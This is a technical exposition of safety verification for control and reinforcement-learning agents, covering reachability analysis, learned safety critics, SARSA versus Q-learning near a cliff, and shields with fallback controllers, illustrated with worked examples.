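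The assumption also limits which calculations are valid. Mitchell, in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, proves that engineers can check worst conduct by calculating forwards from the starting states or backwards from failure, and can do either for each separate time or over the whole horizon. For best conduct, only the backward calculation over the whole horizon, called the backward reachable tube, always gives the right answer. A calculation for each separate time can miss a crash, because an input that keeps the system out of the unsafe set at a later time may take it through that set earlier.

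Mitchell uses the example of a vehicle to show how the forward calculation fails. The vehicle moves right at one unit per second and can also move up or down at up to that speed. An obstacle stands three units beyond the starting area. If the obstacle is four units tall, every vehicle can get around it, but if it is eight units tall, a vehicle heading for its middle cannot. The forward calculation collects the places that, whatever the steering signal, at least one vehicle from the starting area reaches. With a tall starting area and the short obstacle, these places overlap the obstacle although every vehicle could avoid it. With a short starting area and the tall obstacle, they do not overlap it although some vehicles are bound to crash.

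### The cost of exact computation

When time and position vary continuously, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which engineers usually solve on a grid. With 31 points along each axis, a problem with three state variables needs 29,791 cells, and one with four needs about 920,000. A quadrotor drone with 13 state variables would need about $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ cells, and storing one four-byte number for each would take roughly 100 million terabytes.

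Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, timed a fast solver on one workstation graphics card. The solver took 8.9 milliseconds on a standard pursuit problem with three variables and 51 points per axis, fast enough to repeat the calculation while a robot is moving. Engineers previously spent minutes or hours on such a calculation and stored the result. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 222 milliseconds with 51, over 13 times as long for about seven times as many grid points. Weekly and Bayen say that the exponential growth remains and that they "only move the constants".

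Even a grid solution is an approximation. On the four-variable problem, their solver's dangerous region was about 7% smaller than that of an established program because the two used different numerical conventions, including at the edge of the grid. With the conventions aligned, they agreed to within 0.6%. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a viability kernel computed on a finite grid may include unsafe states. Its own method is conservative at any grid resolution.

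Engineers can handle more variables if the problem has a convenient structure. Bansal and colleagues report exact results for a ten-variable quadrotor model whose equations separate into smaller groups. For linear systems, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* presents a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

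Checking the worst conduct often takes less computation than checking the best, since it only requires following everything the system could do. Mitchell cites results for systems with hundreds of dimensions, obtained by methods that follow trajectories in this way. Kaynama and colleagues use such methods to find best-conduct sets. They start with all the states that satisfy the constraints, keep those from which some input leads back into the set one step later, and repeat. Each round needs only a maximal reachable set, which existing tools compute efficiently. They applied this to a safety problem in anaesthesia with seven variables. Their version for linear systems represents sets as ellipsoids and deliberately underestimates the safe region, because an overestimate would include states from which failure is inevitable.

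### Learned values and the effect of discounting

For larger problems, researchers train a neural network to estimate $V(s)$. The network needs no grid, but its estimates satisfy the recursion only approximately. In an exact solution, every state with a positive value has an action that leads to another such state. With a network's estimates, this property can fail at any state, and a small error near the boundary can change whether a state is classified as safe.

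Training also runs into the problem of multiple solutions. If a network's estimates for the staircase fell to 0 in every cell, further updates would leave them there. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, researchers prefer updates that are *contractions*, meaning that each update shrinks the difference between any two estimates by at least a fixed factor, so that early mistakes fade. Jaime Fisac and others achieved this in 2019 by adding a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

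$$V_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\,l(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, l(s),\; \max_a \min_d V_\gamma(s') \Big\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ acts as the probability that the episode continues for another step. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the update is a contraction only if $\gamma$ is below 1, but the values become correct only as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Lowering $\gamma$ therefore makes training more stable but the values less accurate.

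The resulting error always makes a state look safer than it is. The discounted formula averages the present margin with a minimum that is never higher than that margin, so the discounted values are never lower than the true ones. Suppose the margin is 1 until failure and −1 afterwards, and that failure is inevitable in $n$ steps. The true value is −1, but the discounted value is $1 - 2\gamma^n$, which is positive once $\gamma^n$ falls below one half. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state counts as safe if the inevitable failure is seven or more steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 69 steps. Discounting therefore brings back a limited horizon, even though the formula seems to cover all future time.

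A larger penalty for failure extends that horizon. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent of a margin of 1 before failure and −25 afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same calculation detects inevitable failures up to 324 steps ahead, instead of 68. The method trains on recorded data and approximates the best conduct using only actions that occur in the recordings, because estimates for other actions would be unreliable. Its safe set therefore also depends on who made the recordings and is no longer strictly policy-independent.

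Other discounted formulas may distort the result less. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) uses one such formula to find the states from which a system can reach a target. In a test with only two state variables, position and speed, discounting changed the values, but the boundary between positive and negative values stayed close to the undiscounted one.

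### How far learned sets can be trusted

Values learned with discounting do not guarantee safety, so Li and colleagues check them after training. A solver searches for a counterexample, which is either a failed state that the network classifies as safe, or a state and action classified as safe that lead to a state where the network classifies no action as safe. The researchers retrain the network on any counterexamples and repeat the check. On four control tasks with three to six inputs, the verified sets had sizes of 0.47 to 0.69, while an ordinary network trained in the same way had a verified set of size zero on every task. The procedure restores the guarantee, but only for very small networks, with hidden layers of 32 units.

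A network's design can also provide part of the guarantee. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the fact that $V(s)$ can never exceed the margin $l(s)$. The network learns only how much to subtract from the margin, and that amount cannot be negative. However inaccurate the network is, it cannot classify a position inside a known obstacle as safe. It can still misjudge a robot that is outside the obstacle but moving too fast to stop.

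In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) focus on the boundary of the safe set, where errors matter most but random samples seldom fall. They calculate trajectories that only just avoid failure and add these to the training data. For a race car with eight state variables, this reduced failures and reproduced the safe set more accurately than random sampling alone.

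Feng and colleagues tested learned values on much larger problems. They train backwards from the end of the horizon, one stretch of time at a time, and freeze the values for each stretch before training the one before it. They choose actions by comparing the values that result from setting each control to its upper and lower limits. Considering only these extremes can make the safe set too small, because a moderate action might have saved the agent. Restricting the disturbance in the same way can make the set too large, because a moderate disturbance might have been worse.

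One test used a quadrotor with 13 state variables that had to fly through a gate. From most random starting states, failure was inevitable. The network classified 3.73% of the state space as safe. Its false-safe rate, the share of states from which the learned policy failed that it had classified as safe, was 0.14%, compared with 1.95% and 67.67% for two earlier methods. It also classified as unsafe about a fifth of the states from which the policy succeeded. On a network problem with 80 variables, the false-safe rate was 2.1%, about the same as for one of the earlier methods. The correct answer was available for comparison because that problem splits into simple parts, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform if all 80 variables affected one another.

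They also trained a network on overhead images to keep a small race car on the track. When the network overrode a badly tuned controller, the simulated car had no collisions in 50 trials on unfamiliar tracks, whereas 48% of trials without the network ended in a collision. Fifty trials are too few to rule out a collision rate of about 6%.

For the quadrotor, Feng and colleagues could certify nearly all of the learned set, 3.65% of the state space, but could certify no states for either earlier method. The certificate guarantees, with extremely high confidence, that at most 1% of the states in the certified set lead to failure. An exact solution would rule out failure from all of them, within its model. The 1% is an average over the set, so the failures could be concentrated in a region where the quadrotor spends most of its time.

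## Computing safety under the agent's own policy

An assessor who knows an agent's policy, or can run it in a simulator, can make the own-conduct judgement by working out what that policy will do, without searching through everything the agent might do.

### Putting the policy's action into the recursion

In the recursion for own conduct, the policy's action $\pi(s)$ replaces the maximum over actions:

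$$V^{\pi}(s) = \min\Big\{\, l(s),\; \min_{d} V^{\pi}(s') \Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $\pi(s)$ and the disturbance $d$. If the policy and the surroundings involve chance, the probability of failure follows a similar equation. It is 1 in the unsafe set, and everywhere else

$$p(s,\pi) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p(s',\pi),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Starting from 0 outside the unsafe set and recomputing $k$ times gives the probability of failure within $k$ steps.

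Hao and colleagues define a policy's feasible set as the states from which the policy satisfies the safety constraints forever with probability 1. *FAITH* (2026) relates such sets to the largest feasible set using "peak harm", the highest value that a measure of harm ever reaches under a given policy. A state is in a policy's feasible set if the policy's peak harm from that state is zero or less, and in the largest feasible set if at least one policy achieves this.

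In the corridor beside the staircase, the largest feasible set was cells 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the robot's policy is to move back from cell 4 but to stay put in cell 3, perhaps because it never reached cell 3 in training. From cell 3 it can slide to cell 2, where no policy can guarantee its safety, so its own feasible set is only cells 4 and 5. If it stayed put in every cell, its feasible set would be empty.

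Random behaviour can also remove states from the set. Suppose the robot in cell 3 moves back 99% of the time and stays put 1% of the time, while the floor carries it one cell towards the stairs at every step. The probability that it leaves cell 3 towards the stairs within 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, and with no time limit it is 1. Cell 3 is therefore infeasible under this policy by the strict definition, and an assessor would need a finite horizon and a tolerance to assess it usefully.

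Hao and colleagues learn the feasible set through a discounted measure of risk. In its simplest form, for a deterministic policy, the risk of a state is $\gamma^{N}$ if the first failure comes after $N$ steps, and 0 if failure never comes. The risk is exactly 0 inside the feasible set and positive outside it, however distant the failure, so discounting does not move the boundary. But a neural network rarely outputs exactly 0, so in practice the researchers treat states with a risk below a small threshold as feasible. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 500 steps from failure has a risk of only 0.0066. Any threshold above that would count the state as feasible, so the method would again miss failures beyond a limited horizon.

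### Simulated runs and safety critics

The simplest way to estimate the probability of failure is to run the policy many times in a simulator and count the failures. This requires no equations and works even for a policy that nobody can write down, but it takes many runs when failures are rare. If $n$ independent runs produce no failure, the assessor can be 95% confident only that the probability is below about $3/n$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest tolerating one fatal accident per billion hours of driving. To show at that confidence that a car meets this standard, the assessor would need to simulate about three billion hours without a fatal accident.

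The simulator can also be wrong. When it is a learned model, its errors build up because each prediction becomes the input for the next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) therefore starts many short simulated runs from states the agent has actually visited. The runs last ten steps, which performed slightly better than five. A run should be long enough to cover the delay between failure becoming inevitable and the failure itself, which for a car is at most the time it needs to stop. Longer runs catch slower failures but give the model's errors more time to grow.

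A *safety critic* is a learned function that estimates the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following some policy afterwards. Once trained, it needs no new simulated runs to produce an estimate. The estimate depends on what the training rule assumes about later conduct. An own-conduct critic is updated using the action that the policy takes next, whereas a best-conduct critic is updated using the least dangerous action available. Two critics trained on the same data can therefore give different, correct estimates for the same action.

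### Walking beside a cliff

A textbook exercise in reinforcement learning shows how much this assumption can change an agent's behaviour. An agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The ten cells between them are a cliff. In UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021), each move has a reward of −1, except that a fall has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The exploration rate is 0.1, so the agent picks one of the four directions at random on one move in ten and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

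After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards a target. Two common algorithms differ only in that target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

In SARSA, $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is random, whereas the Q-learning target assumes the best next action regardless of what the agent does. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes simulations with a higher exploration rate of 0.3, in which the Q-learning agent learned to walk right above the cliff and the SARSA agent kept a safe distance. The path along the cliff is best if all later actions are also best.

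Without random moves, the path along the edge takes 13 moves and has a return of −13. Paths one and two rows further from the cliff return −15 and −17. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the agent has a 2.5% chance of randomly stepping down at each cell, which gives it about a 22% chance of falling as it passes the ten cliff cells. Each fall subtracts 100 from the return and makes the agent start again. The average return on the edge path drops to about −50, while each of the other two paths averages between −20 and −25. Q-learning's estimates would be correct only if the agent made no random moves.

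The UBC lecture shows the same effect in a world of six states with a reward of 10 and a penalty of 100, where the agent takes the highest-valued action 80% of the time. After 40 million iterations, Q-learning valued the best first move at 19.1. SARSA gave its highest value, 6.8, to a different first move that avoided the risk of the penalty. Part of the difference between these values comes from the time the agent wastes on random moves rather than from the danger of the penalty.

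Neither algorithm is safer in every use. Engineers often train a Q-learning agent with random exploration and then switch the exploration off. The edge path is then the best one, and a SARSA agent trained at a fixed exploration rate would keep making a needless detour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that SARSA also converges to the optimal values if exploration fades to nothing while the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. The policy that the training rule assumes should match the one that will run when a fall has real consequences. Because the two algorithms assume different policies, they also respond differently when people interrupt them.

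### What recent methods gain from each set

Hao and colleagues train with a critic that estimates the current policy's own risk. They compared their method with feasible region iteration, an earlier method that expands its safe region towards the largest feasible set, on four simulated driving and walking tasks. On a task with a simulated car, their policy violated the constraints in 0.48% of episodes, compared with 6.56% for the earlier method, and its return was slightly lower (28.6 against 30.7). On a racing-car task, their policy's violation rate was 4.5%, compared with 83.6% for the earlier method, but its return was much lower (13.9 against 25.9). On the simplest task, the violation rates were almost equal. The two methods also learn from data in different ways, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from the choice of safe region.

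In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) use the largest feasible set instead. Where their critic estimates that a safe continuation exists, the policy learns to pursue reward using only actions that the critic classifies as safe. Elsewhere, it learns to reduce the worst violation still to come. They tested this on a simulated running robot with a speed limit. Over five training runs, the robot exceeded the limit on an average of 0.0 steps per episode, with a reward of 2,754. Two methods that only had to keep the average below 25 steps reached 28.3 and 42.0, with slightly lower rewards. But aiming for the largest feasible set evidently does not guarantee reaching it. Another method based on reachability averaged 391.7 steps over the limit, because two of its five training runs produced policies that broke the limit at almost every step.

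To test their critic, Li, Kim and Herbert used it to classify starting states and then ran the trained policy from each of them. The critic estimates whether the best possible policy would stay safe from a state, while the run shows whether the trained policy does. When the trained policy fails from a state classified as safe, the critic may have been wrong, or a safe policy may exist that training did not find. An engineer would fix the first fault by retraining the critic and the second by retraining the policy.

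The best-conduct estimate also depends slightly on the policy. An exact calculation would compare all actions, but this one compares only an action drawn from the policy and random variations on it. If a safe action is far from anything the policy would do, the comparison misses it and the state looks more dangerous than it is. With 32 candidate actions instead of 8, a simulated quadrotor had no observed violations, but it followed its target less closely.

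Xue and colleagues combine both kinds of conduct. They remove every failure from their training recordings, so they have to produce failures in simulation. They run the current policy, with some random noise, in a learned model, and use the runs that end in a violation to estimate the largest feasible set. A language model first uses a description of the constraint to write a stricter definition of failure that also covers states close to the unsafe set. The simulated runs then reach a failure sooner, before the learned model's errors grow large. The researchers added this procedure to three existing methods and tested them on 17 tasks, counting a task as safe if its normalised cost was at most 1.

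| Existing method | Average cost, before → after | Average reward, before → after | Safe tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 | 2 → 8 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 1 → 12 |
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0 → 15 |

Safety improved greatly, but the average reward fell by half or more in every case. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since the original policies earned part of their reward by breaking the constraints. The stricter definition of failure probably also contributed, because it rules out some safe states.

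### When an action has no safety status of its own

All these methods assign a safety value to a state, or to a state and an action together. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives an example in which such a value is not enough to determine safety. Two policies begin in state $S$ with the same action $a$, and both use a state $B$. One policy continues with the actions $a$ and $b$, and is safe at a level of 0.8. The other repeats an action $c$ and is certain to end in a state it can never leave. Whether $B$, or action $a$ in $S$, is safe therefore depends on the rest of the policy. In the terms used here, $B$ is safe by best conduct and unsafe by worst conduct.

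Moldovan and Abbeel point out that the number of visits matters as well as the states visited. Suppose a rover's only route out of its base crosses loose sand, and each crossing has a 10% chance of trapping it for good. One trip out and back takes two crossings, which the rover survives with probability $0.9^2$, or 81%. A required level of 80% therefore allows one trip but not two, since the chance of surviving two is 66%. If someone checked each trip separately, every trip would pass, because a rover that is back at base always has an 81% chance of surviving the next one. Yet the chance of surviving ten such trips is 12%. A best-conduct check with a tolerance above zero can fail this way whenever someone repeats it without subtracting the risk already taken.

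Moldovan and Abbeel therefore apply the safety requirement to whole policies. They imagine that someone may recall the agent at a random time $T$, with the same probability of recall at every step. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{reach home from } S_T \text{ by following } \pi_r)\big] \;\ge\; \delta,$$

where $S_T$ is the agent's state when the recall comes. The expectation covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how its surroundings work. The definition assumes own conduct before the recall and best conduct after it.

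A single return policy has to work well enough across all the environments the agent thinks possible. Suppose the way home leads through either an upper or a lower passage, with equal probability, and the agent cannot tell which. A way home exists in both cases, but an agent that must commit to one passage has only a 50% chance of finding it.

Averaging the possible environments into one would also give the wrong answer. Suppose a gate has a button that either always opens it or never does, again with equal probability. An agent that keeps pressing the button has a one-half chance of getting through. In the averaged model, however, each press works half the time, so the agent is certain to get through eventually.

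Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the requirement with a stricter one that is easier to compute. They use the averaged model but subtract a penalty from every action whose effects are uncertain. For the gate, the penalty is 0.5 per press. If $v$ is the lower bound on the chance of getting home, then $v = -0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5v$, which gives $v = 0$. The bound is valid, since the true value is 0.5, but an agent using it would never rely on the gate. The method first finds the best return policy from every state, then finds the exploration policy that learns most while meeting the stricter requirement. It handled grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

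Being able to return is a narrower requirement than avoiding every kind of failure. A rover that breaks a valuable instrument and then drives home still satisfies it. The requirement suits exploration, where the main danger is to the agent itself and nobody can list the traps in advance.

### When the policy depends on the judgement

Moldovan and Abbeel can calculate the return policy first because it does not depend on how the agent explores. If an agent instead judges safety by its own future conduct and uses that judgement to choose its actions, the judgement and the policy depend on each other, so neither can be calculated first.

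Suppose a delivery robot on a railway crossing needs four seconds to clear the track and detects a train that will arrive in six. The robot halts whenever its safety critic classifies the current state as unsafe, and otherwise drives on. If the critic classifies the state as safe, the robot clears the track in time. If the critic classifies it as unsafe, the robot halts on the track and the train hits it. Either classification would be correct, because it leads to the outcome it predicts, so predicting the robot's conduct more accurately cannot show which one the critic should give.

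Engineers commonly train such a system by fitting the critic to the current policy, adjusting the policy to the new critic, and repeating. The outcome depends entirely on the initial policy. If that policy drives on, the critic learns to rate the crossing as safe and the robot continues to drive on, whereas if it halts, the critic learns to rate the crossing as deadly and the robot continues to halt.

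Training can also cycle if the engineers update the critic and the policy simultaneously, each from the other's previous version. Suppose the policy is to drive on, but the critic rates the situation unsafe. The new critic, fitted to driving on, rates the situation safe, while the new policy, following the old critic, is to halt. After one more update, the critic again rates the situation unsafe and the policy is again to drive on.

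In other cases there is no consistent answer. For example, the car 60 m from the wall might brake at once if the verdict is "unsafe" but wait 1.5 seconds if it is "safe". It needs 63.3 m to stop if it waits, so it hits the wall, but only 33.3 m if it brakes at once. Each verdict therefore leads to behavior that makes it false, and strict alternation switches between them forever. If the car instead braked at once with a probability equal to its estimated risk $p$, it would crash with probability $1-p$, and the only consistent estimate would be one half. That estimate would be accurate, but the policy would be very bad because the car would crash half the time.

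A best-conduct calculation avoids this circularity because its result does not depend on the current policy. The crossing is safe by best conduct because the robot can clear the track, and the calculation also gives the action that makes it safe. Keswani and colleagues note a difficulty of this kind, that training a policy jointly with its own value functions can cause instability. A critic for the largest feasible set has a fixed target, at least in principle, and engineers can train it before the policy.

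Changing how the robot uses its own-conduct critic can also help. The robot could compare the risk of halting with the risk of driving on for one more second, instead of halting after every bad verdict. At first both look fatal, because the critic's estimates are based on a policy of halting a second later. But in the last second before the robot clears the track, driving on is better. Once the policy changes there, driving on becomes better one second earlier, and so on back to the start. This works if the engineers evaluate every position on the crossing. A robot that learns only from experience and always halts in its first second on the crossing never collects data from the last second.

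*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) restricts exploration to a "feasible zone" of states and actions from which, according to its model, the agent can always continue safely. The zone's size depends on how uncertain the model is, and the agent can reduce that uncertainty only with data from inside the zone. An agent that starts with a very uncertain model may therefore have little room to improve it.

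Hao and colleagues keep the own-conduct critic but change the policy in small steps. When the direction that raises the reward fastest conflicts with the direction that lowers the risk fastest, they remove from each the part that opposes the other and combine what is left. They prove that each such step raises the reward and lowers the average risk if the step is short enough and both directions are exact. Under those conditions, the risk cannot swing back and forth while the two aims conflict. In practice, they estimate the directions from samples and a critic that is still learning, so the proof does not cover the trained system.

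Even an accurate own-conduct critic becomes outdated when the policy changes, whether through further training or because someone uses the critic to override actions. Thomas and colleagues compare their method with two that use a critic to override actions. One rejects actions that its critic rates as too risky, and the other switches to a separate recovery policy. Because the overrides become part of the agent's conduct, a critic fitted to the original policy would overestimate the danger where an override prevents a failure and underestimate it where an override causes one, as when the robot halts on the crossing.

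## Shields and fallback controllers

Engineers can often limit an agent whose behavior they cannot predict. A *shield*, which control engineers usually call a *safety filter*, checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that would make it impossible to guarantee safety afterwards. The replacement often comes from a *fallback policy*, which is fixed and simple, such as braking to a halt. The agent can then follow any policy, even one that nobody understands, because the engineer only has to predict the fallback.

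Shields are most useful for agents that learn by trial and error. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the guarantees that different learning methods offer. It lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the surroundings, so any guarantee has to come from outside the learned policy.

### Why one check per step is enough

A state is *recoverable* if the fallback policy, starting there, would avoid the unsafe set forever under any disturbance within the assumed bounds. The shield executes the proposed action if every state that action could lead to is recoverable. Otherwise, it executes the fallback's action.

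Suppose the present state is recoverable. If the shield executes the agent's action, the next state is recoverable because the shield has just checked it. If it executes the fallback's action, the next state is recoverable because continuing to follow the fallback avoids failure forever. So if the first state is recoverable, every later state is too, and none of them is in the unsafe set.

This proof by induction does not depend on the agent's policy. A recoverable state is safe if the fallback takes over, and with the shield in place it is safe even if the agent acts as badly as possible. The shield may keep postponing the fallback and never use it. This is harmless when the aim is to avoid something, but when the agent must eventually complete a task, the task may never get done, as in the procrastination paradox.

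A shield cannot simulate the fallback forever, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) simulates it for a fixed number of steps and checks that it reaches a state where the robot can safely remain, such as standing still. If the fallback doesn't reach such a state within those steps, the shield can treat the starting state as unrecoverable, which may slow the robot down but cannot make it unsafe.

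### The car with a shield

Suppose the car from the earlier example is 100 m from the wall, driving at 20 m/s, and its policy is never to brake. The shield checks the car once a second, and the fallback is to brake at 6 m/s², which stops the car in 33.3 m.

| Distance to the wall | Distance after one more second at 20 m/s | Enough to brake? | The shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 80 m | yes | drive on |
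| 80 m | 60 m | yes | drive on |
| 60 m | 40 m | yes | drive on |
| 40 m | 20 m | no | brake |

The car brakes from 40 m and stops 6.7 m from the wall. Without a shield, it had to be 140 m away to be safe by worst conduct, and even then it was safe for only five seconds. With the shield, it is safe from 100 m with no time limit, even if it tries to accelerate. One second of full acceleration would leave it 77.5 m from the wall at 25 m/s. It could still stop in 52.1 m, so the shield would allow this. Another second of acceleration would leave it 50 m away at 30 m/s, and it would need 75 m to stop, so the shield would brake instead.

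Bastani's shield returns control to the agent as soon as that is safe, without waiting for the robot to stop. In this example, the agent would get control back after three seconds of braking, with the car moving at 2 m/s and 7 m from the wall. The car would creep forward for three more seconds before the shield braked again and stopped it 0.67 m from the wall.

Now suppose the brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s², while the shield still assumes 6. The car needs 44.4 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 6.3 m/s. The shield applied its rule correctly every time, but with the wrong deceleration. The first sign of the fault comes after one second of braking, when the car is travelling at 15.5 m/s instead of 14, and by then nothing can prevent the crash. A brief brake test at 100 m would have revealed the fault in time. A shield with the correct figure would have braked at 60 m and stopped the car 15.6 m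 from the wall.

### Four designs

The main designs differ in how much they compute in advance.

| Design | Computed beforehand | Checked at each step | Executed if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised shield | All states from which some policy can stay safe | Whether the action is certain to lead to one of those states | Another action that does |
| Probabilistic shield | The lowest achievable probability of failure after each action | Whether the action is much riskier than the safest one | One of the safest actions |
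| Model predictive shielding | A fallback policy and the states where it can hold the system | Whether the fallback would still work after the action | The fallback's next action |
| Predictive safety filter | A set of states in which a simple controller can keep the system | Whether a safe plan from the next state into that set exists | The first step of a safe plan from the present state |

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield by solving a game between the agent and its environment. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when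 the tank holds more than 93 litres, because six litres could flow in before the valve may close again. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because three could drain before a closed valve may reopen.

The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the agent's choice afterwards. In a simulated driving task, the shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. If the shield corrects the agent's choices, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

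Classical shields of this kind allow no risk, which can rule out nearly every action when chance is involved. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield that blocks an action only if its probability of failure is more than a chosen multiple of the lowest probability available. The paper tests shields that look ten steps ahead in the arcade game Pac-Man. In a small maze with one ghost, the share of training games that the agent won rose from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, it rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four it stayed at zero, because the ghosts could surround the player over more than ten steps. The shield for the largest maze took five and a half hours to compute.

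These probabilities assume that every later choice will be the safest one available. Jansen and colleagues point out that a series of bad choices can still make failure very likely. They considered assuming the worst later choices instead, but such a shield could leave the agent with no permitted action in some states. Designers of probabilistic shields therefore again have to choose between assuming the best and the worst later conduct.

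Bastani's method, model predictive shielding, does most of its computation while the robot is running. This suits a robot in unfamiliar surroundings, because the shield only has to deal with the obstacles present. The method assumes accurate sensors and exactly known dynamics. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends it to systems that involve chance.

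A predictive safety filter searches for a new plan at each step instead of testing one fixed fallback. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, count an action as safe if some policy would satisfy the constraints at every later time. They say this policy should ideally be the agent's own, but that engineers usually fix a simpler one in advance to save computation. According to Bastani, work on such filters up to 2019 focused on linear systems, where the search is easy enough to run at every step.

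### When some risk is acceptable

A shield that allows some risk must make assumptions about the agent. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show this with a small example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each offering a harmless action and one that always causes failure, and the shield tolerates a 50% chance of failure. The agent is within that tolerance if it would take the fatal action in only one of the rooms, but not if it would do so in both.

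If the coin sends the agent to the first room and the agent chooses the fatal action, the shield cannot determine whether the agent's policy is acceptable, because that depends on what the agent would have done in the other room. Blocking the action may interfere with an acceptable policy, while permitting it may let through an unacceptable one. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every tolerance strictly between 0 and 1, there are situations in which no shield can avoid both errors. This problem does not arise when the tolerance is zero.

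Two proposed shields make opposite assumptions about how the agent would have acted where the shield has not observed it. The *optimistic* shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible, and the *pessimistic* shield assumes it would have acted as dangerously as possible. Suppose an agent meets three hazards in a row, each with a 10% chance of causing failure. It can avoid the first two but not the third, and the tolerance is 20%. Accepting one avoidable hazard gives a total risk of 19%, while accepting both gives 27.1%. If the agent tries to accept both, the optimistic shield permits the first and blocks the second, while the pessimistic shield blocks the first and permits the second.

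Either shield keeps the risk at 19% here. But in the coin-toss example, the optimistic shield permits the fatal action in both rooms, so an agent that takes it in both is certain to fail. The pessimistic shield always keeps the risk within the tolerance, but in the researchers' experiments it was as restrictive as a classical shield.

Both shields need a record of the risks already taken. Jansen and colleagues' threshold rule keeps no such record, so it can allow small risks that add up to more than the tolerance, just as checking each of the rover's trips across loose sand separately can.

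Heck and colleagues also build shields that start by permitting only the safest actions and then add the agent's recorded choices one at a time, as long as the total risk stays within the tolerance. They tested one on a simulated delivery drone with a tolerance of 20%. Without a shield, a policy that ignored safety failed 24% of the time. It failed just as often under a version of the threshold rule, which blocked none of its actions. A classical shield prevented every failure but allowed only 21% of the agent's actions. The new shield allowed 66%, with a 20% probability of failure.

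### How much a simple fallback gives up

The recoverable states always lie within the largest safe set, and how much of that set they cover depends on the fallback. The car's fallback covers the whole set, because hard braking is also the best conduct. If the fallback braked more gently, at 4 m/s², the car would need 50 m to stop, and the shield would take over at 60 m instead of 40 m. The shield would also treat a car 45 m from the wall as unrecoverable, although hard braking would stop it in time.

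Halting can be useless as a fallback. For the robot beside the staircase, staying put isn't safe from any cell, but if the fallback is to move away from the stairs until it reaches the wall, all three cells of the largest safe set are recoverable. In Bastani's example of a cart balancing an upright pole, the pole can in theory stay upright on its own, but a tiny push would topple it, so the fallback has to keep correcting the balance.

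A simple fallback takes little computation to check because simulating it takes a fixed number of steps, while the largest safe set often takes too much computation to find. But a simulation that is too short makes the shield needlessly strict. The car takes 3.3 seconds to stop from 20 m/s. If the shield simulated only three seconds of braking, the simulation would end before the car stopped, and the shield would forbid driving at 20 m/s even on an empty road.

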